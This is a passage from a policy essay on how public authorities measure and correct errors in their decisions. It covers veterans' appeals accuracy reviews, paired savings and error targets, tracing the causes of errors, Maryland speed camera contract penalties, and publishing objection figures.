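The three-quarters figure needs the same caution as a tribunal's overturn rate, because veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The court also often returns a case because the Board explained its decision badly, which doesn't mean the veteran was entitled to the money. The one-sixth figure is harder to dismiss because it compares two readings of the same decisions. One of the researchers, David Ames, used to run the review office and may have wanted to prove his doubts about it right, but random selection left him little room to influence the main result.

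The Board's reviewers still look only for errors the Board calls "undebatable", according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2022 they found at least one such error in 144 of 1,779 drafts, an accuracy rate of 91.9% against a goal of 92%. Between 2019 and 2022 the court returned at least part of more than 80% of the cases that reached it. The Board didn't check whether judges corrected the errors reviewers reported to them, and it had lost the original error data for two of the four years.

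An authority has good reasons to ignore trivial mistakes, but it shouldn't be the only one to decide which mistakes are trivial. A simple way to test its judgment is to check how its own auditors had marked decisions that a tribunal has overturned. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, advice from a federal body that studies administrative procedure, recommends that agencies periodically assess whether their quality checks work.

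### Reporting errors beside savings

The Board issued 85,288 decisions in 2018, up from 52,661 in 2017, while its reported accuracy was 94%. One judge, who had felt forced to sign poor decisions, told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed."

A paired target sets a figure for savings, speed or volume beside one for errors. A welfare authority, for example, could report the money it saved alongside its wrong decisions, the time it took to restore wrongly stopped payments and the money it returned. Pairing the figures makes it harder to present a cut in checking as pure gain. The Board had a paired target on paper, and its experience suggests that pairing does little if the authority also controls how errors are counted.

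The number of successful objections is a poor choice for the second figure. Suppose an authority makes 10,000 decisions a year and successful objections fall from 400 to 200.

| | First year | Second year, better decisions | Second year, harder objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of wrongly treated people who object and win | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Successful objections | 400 | 200 | 200 |
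| Wrong decisions left standing | 600 | 300 | 800 |

In the middle column, the authority has halved its errors. In the last column, it may have shortened the deadline for objecting or moved the objection form to a website that many people can't use. The objection figures are the same in both columns, but auditors who checked a random 400 of the unchanged decisions would find about 12 errors in the middle case and 33 in the last.

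Savings figures have a similar weakness. If an authority stops 10,000 payments of £1,000 each and 15% of the stoppages are wrong, its real savings are £8.5 million. If it deducts only the money it returns after successful objections, say £400,000, it will report £9.6 million. By making objections harder and halving those repayments, it can raise the figure to £9.8 million. Deducting the value of wrongful stoppages, as estimated by an audit, removes this advantage because the result stays at £8.5 million however few people object. The main cost is the audit, and a sample of 400 stoppages would give the figure a margin of error of about £350,000.

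An average time to restore payments can also mislead if it covers only closed cases. If 90 families get their money back after two weeks and ten are still waiting after 20 weeks, the average for closed cases is two weeks. The authority should publish the number still waiting and how long they have waited.

American unemployment insurance programs have the data for a good paired target but don't fully use them. Their headline improper payment rate, as defined in the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*, leaves out people who wrongly get nothing, as the error rate in food assistance does. Michigan's 2025 figures are a partial example of pairing. Moody on the Market's *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report* reports that the state made 89% of first payments within 21 days, had an improper payment rate of 21% and took an average of 24 days to resolve a first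 appeal. Publishing these figures together at least shows that the state did better on speed than on accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the pairing changed how anyone worked.

### Tracing an error to its cause

When an authority loses a case, it could have a duty to record the cause and search for other people affected by the same cause. In Ruth's case, "wrong income" would be too vague to search for, but "payroll record attached to the wrong insurance number" would let the tax office look for records in which the employee's name and date of birth don't match the number.

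The amount of work depends on the records. A query like this takes little, but the British review of Carer's Allowance requires checking nearly eight files for each carer wronged. It would make sense to require a short inquiry into every successful objection and a full search only when the cause could plausibly affect others.

The unemployment audits show some of what tracing can find. In Georgia, incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in refusals based on past earnings, which suggests that the state should improve its wage records before it retrains its staff. Most states must also consider more recent earnings if a worker's earlier ones are too low. O'Rourke reports that only 39% of the workers refused for low earnings in those states received a decision on this second test. Few of the rest would have known to object that the second calculation was missing.

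The Board of Veterans' Appeals collected similar information but made little use of it. It recorded why the court returned cases, and about three-quarters of the reasons concerned inadequate explanations. Officials told the auditors that they had not analysed the underlying causes. One type of error fell from about 20% of all errors to 4% in 2022, and nobody could explain the drop. In 2017, however, the Board analysed the returned cases in one area of disability law and then trained judges to handle them differently.

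A tracing duty could backfire, because it makes each successful objection more expensive for the authority. A reviewer who knows that upholding Ruth's objection will start a search through thousands of files has a reason to reject it. The reviewer could also uphold it but attribute the mistake to "new evidence from the claimant", so that no search follows. A separate team with its own budget should therefore do the tracing, and auditors should check a sample of the recorded causes.

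Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a related proposal for reviews of AI decisions, with published timelines and remedies that correct "both outcomes and rules". The proposal draws on legal and social theory, and the paper does not test whether such remedies reduce errors. Courts might eventually require something similar. Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer (2027), in the forthcoming article *The New Due Process*, argue that due process must cover how institutions ensure accuracy across all their cases, as well as the opportunities they give to people able to use them. They write about civil courts, where many people have no lawyer, but the argument applies at least as well to benefit offices.

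### Making contractors pay for errors

Maryland requires local authorities' speed camera contracts to make contractors pay for errors. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Chapter 587 (House Bill 988)* (2025), which extends the rules to cameras on a toll road, a contractor owes damages if more than 5% of the violations it submits in a year are erroneous. The damages are at least half the fine for each erroneous violation, plus any money the authority has reimbursed. The authority can also cancel the contract if errors exceed a threshold set in the contract.

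With a fine of $40 and 10,000 submitted violations, a contractor owes nothing for 500 errors but at least $10,020 for 501. This jump gives a contractor close to the limit a strong reason to dispute individual errors, and gives one far below it no financial reason to improve. The overall error rate can also hide a serious fault in a single camera. If one of 20 cameras is wrong 80% of the time and the others are perfect, the overall rate is only 4%. A charge for every error, with a separate limit for each camera, would work better.

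The definition of an error matters here too, because it covers only inaccuracies due to a technical variable under the contractor's control, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. A badly calibrated camera would count, but a mistake in the state's vehicle records probably wouldn't. That is fair to the contractor, but it means drivers need someone else to correct other errors. The official who reviews a disputed citation cannot work for the contractor, which is a useful safeguard. That official also can't classify a citation as erroneous solely because a court dismissed it.

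Maryland also limits the incentive to issue more fines. The Maryland General Assembly's *HB929* (2014) widened a ban on fees that depend on the number of citations issued or paid. The ban is probably the easier reform to copy, because it removes a bad incentive without requiring anyone to measure accuracy. The statutes show that contracts can include such terms, but not that the terms have reduced errors.

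An authority could instead pay a bonus for accuracy that independent auditors have verified in a random sample. This covers errors that drivers never noticed, but chance affects the result. A contractor whose true error rate is 5% will exceed 5% in nearly half of all samples of 400, so the bonus should rise gradually as the error rate falls. Contractors will also charge more for taking on the risk. For complicated software such as Deloitte's Medicaid systems, the contract should specify which faults the company must correct for free.

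### Publishing objections and their results

Most of these figures would cost little to publish once an authority had collected them. Algorithm registers already describe the systems, so the figures would fit naturally there. A city's entry for its camera cars could list the number of fines, objections and successful objections each year, the reasons for cancelling fines, and the results of any audit. Researchers and journalists could then notice a fault that looks like bad luck to each driver.

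Data from American health insurers show how little such figures may reveal without an audit. The insurers are private companies, but those selling plans on the public insurance marketplaces have to report refusals and appeals. KFF, a health policy organisation, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* that patients appealed against fewer than 1% of refused claims and that insurers upheld 66% of the refusals they reconsidered. Successful appeals therefore changed at most about one refusal in 300. That could mean nearly all the refusals were right, or that hardly any patients thought an appeal worth the effort. Insurers also don't report which services they refused. The published data on appeals to outside reviewers leave out small numbers, so KFF could not calculate how often those reviewers upheld refusals.

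Publication can also draw criticism to the wrong authorities, since a newspaper may well call the Dutch city with the most lenient reviewers the most careless. Officials who fear such coverage could settle complaints by telephone and leave them out of the count. To prevent this, authorities should count any request to change a decision as an objection, however the person makes it.

Small municipalities would find the audit figure hardest to produce, because a sample of 400 costs a town about as much as it costs a ministry. They could share a team of auditors or combine several years of smaller samples.
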